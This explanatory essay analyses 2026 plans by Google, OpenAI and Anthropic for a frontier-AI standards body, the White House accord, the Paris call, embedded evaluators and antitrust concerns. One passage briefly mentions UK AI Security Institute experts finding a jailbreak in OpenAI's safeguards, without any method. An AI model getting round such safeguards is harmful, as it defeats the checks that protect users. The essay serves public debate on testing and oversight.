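In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early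 in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch had been reported by 4 December 2026.

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has announced what enforcement powers it would have. The companies haven't settled whether it would run tests itself, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some members of the working group want more testing than CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can do with its current resources, but they haven't decided how to divide the work with it.

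Members' results would be much more comparable if the authority ran one suite on all their models, because that would remove the laboratory effect from comparisons between them. If it only certified auditors, two developers could hire different auditors to run different tests.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, but FINRA has legal backing that the authority would lack. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. A developer that left the AI authority could keep selling its models. Membership would have real value only if large customers, insurers or a government asked for it.

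Political pressure helps explain why the three companies are going ahead anyway. Stan reports that they first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the leading laboratories must set up a standards body even without government support. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, so they weren't just a response to the public alarm of September.

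Meta may stay out of a shared suite. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta and many developers of open models are expected to fall outside the first round of assessments. A suite run only on the founding companies' models could help a customer choose between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, but the customer could infer nothing about Meta's models from their absence, because Meta objects to the whole arrangement.

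### Promises that don't require a common test

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits developers to less. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. An auditor could confirm that two companies' controls work as intended even if the companies ran no tests in common.

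Meta's signature suggests that the accord requires little of its signatories. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, argues that the signatories already had all four layers. If that is right, the accord gives them some good publicity without requiring them to publish results that could embarrass them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still produce a common suite.

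In November a different group signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. Committing to develop a common standard is also easier than committing to a particular one, because nobody yet knows whose model will do well on a standard that hasn't been written.

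Embedded evaluators are a more demanding idea. These are outside testers who work inside a developer with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic promised in September to give third-party evaluators permanent access at that level, and OpenAI said it would do the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what such evaluators would need:

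- independence, including no payment that depends on the findings
- several evaluation organisations per company, free to say where they disagree
- the right to publish methods and findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work

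Some of the signatories work for organisations that could be paid to do the embedding, so they have a financial interest in the idea, but the conditions are still sensible. The right to publish would make it harder for a developer to withhold a bad result, and access to logs would let evaluators see how many times the developer had run the test. These conditions would deal with two weaknesses in the disclosure argument: untested models and scores that nobody can check.

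Having several evaluators at each company wouldn't by itself make results comparable. If one organisation tests Anthropic's model for cyber risk and another tests OpenAI's, each with its own tasks, both findings may be reliable and still not show which model is more dangerous. Having several evaluators could help if they all ran a few common tasks, since that would show how much results depend on who runs the tests.

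The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator and can't require developers to use its methods, but it publishes its testing software, Inspect, and contributes to the international network's guidance on good practice. This makes it easier to test models in a common way, and METR adopted Inspect voluntarily. Developers that let the institute test their models can also learn of weaknesses in time to fix them before criminals find them, such as the jailbreak its experts found in OpenAI's safeguards.

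Free software and expert help should attract developers that find testing expensive or difficult, but are much less likely to persuade those that fear a bad public result. The institute could offer to keep results private, which would probably increase participation, but buyers would then have no results to compare.

### Would the leading companies write the tests?

A company that helps write a suite can influence who does well on it. It may suggest tasks that resemble its own training exercises, or a harness that suits its own model. This can happen unintentionally, as the poor fit between Anthropic's harness and OpenAI's models showed.

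Expensive requirements could also keep out smaller rivals. If testing costs $1 million per model, it adds 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 10% to that of a $10 million one. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Mistral has made a similar complaint about a few companies making safety decisions behind closed doors, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Both companies later signed the Paris call, so they don't seem to object to common standards themselves.

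The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce American antitrust law, has also called the laboratories' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. That law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint standards can be legal, and courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

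Companies that stand to lose from a shared standard can pack the vote on it, as a case from another industry shows. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipes that protect electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential private safety code. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the leading steel conduit producer could not escape antitrust liability by arguing that it was only trying to influence a code that governments would later adopt.

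By that logic, the legally safest agreement for AI developers would be to run the same public tests, report the results in the same way and let any company join. An agreement to hold back every model that failed would carry more legal risk because it would restrict what the companies sell. Using a test that open models could not pass for reasons unrelated to danger would also carry more risk. Developers would also have to avoid sharing launch dates or prices while arranging the testing.

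The companies can reply that they asked for government oversight first. OpenAI's June proposal would give CAISI a larger role, and Altman still says he would welcome a federal framework. Hassabis justified industry funding by citing the cost of skilled staff and computing power for large-scale tests. That is a fair point, since an underfunded evaluator would have to rely even more on the developers. None of this settles who would choose the tasks. Companies could pay for a suite without choosing its tasks if the money came from a fixed levy and the task writers had no stake in any developer.

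Some reformers would rather have governments authorise several competing private oversight bodies. Competition might keep costs down and weaken the leading companies' control. But developers could then choose among rival tests again, and pick the body whose tests suited them best.

### Developers have already weakened some safety pledges

A developer that adopts a suite may not keep using it. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

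Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This lack of neutrality matters more for the grades it gave the companies than for this finding, which anyone can check by comparing a company's old pledge with its new one.

The pledges were easy to make when models were far from the danger limits. They became harder to keep as models approached those limits, because a company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals. A shared suite with a danger threshold could fail in the same way. Developers might willingly run it while every model scored 20% against a threshold of 50%, then find fault with it when one model reached 48%.

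Running a suite is much cheaper than pausing development, though, so these broken pledges don't show that developers would abandon a suite that only required them to test and publish. Rivals could also see immediately if a developer failed to publish, whereas a secret training run is hard to detect. A promise to publish as long as the others do might therefore last longer than a similar promise to pause. In the example with a publishing cost of 12, the developer with 60 keeps publishing for as long as buyers expect it to.
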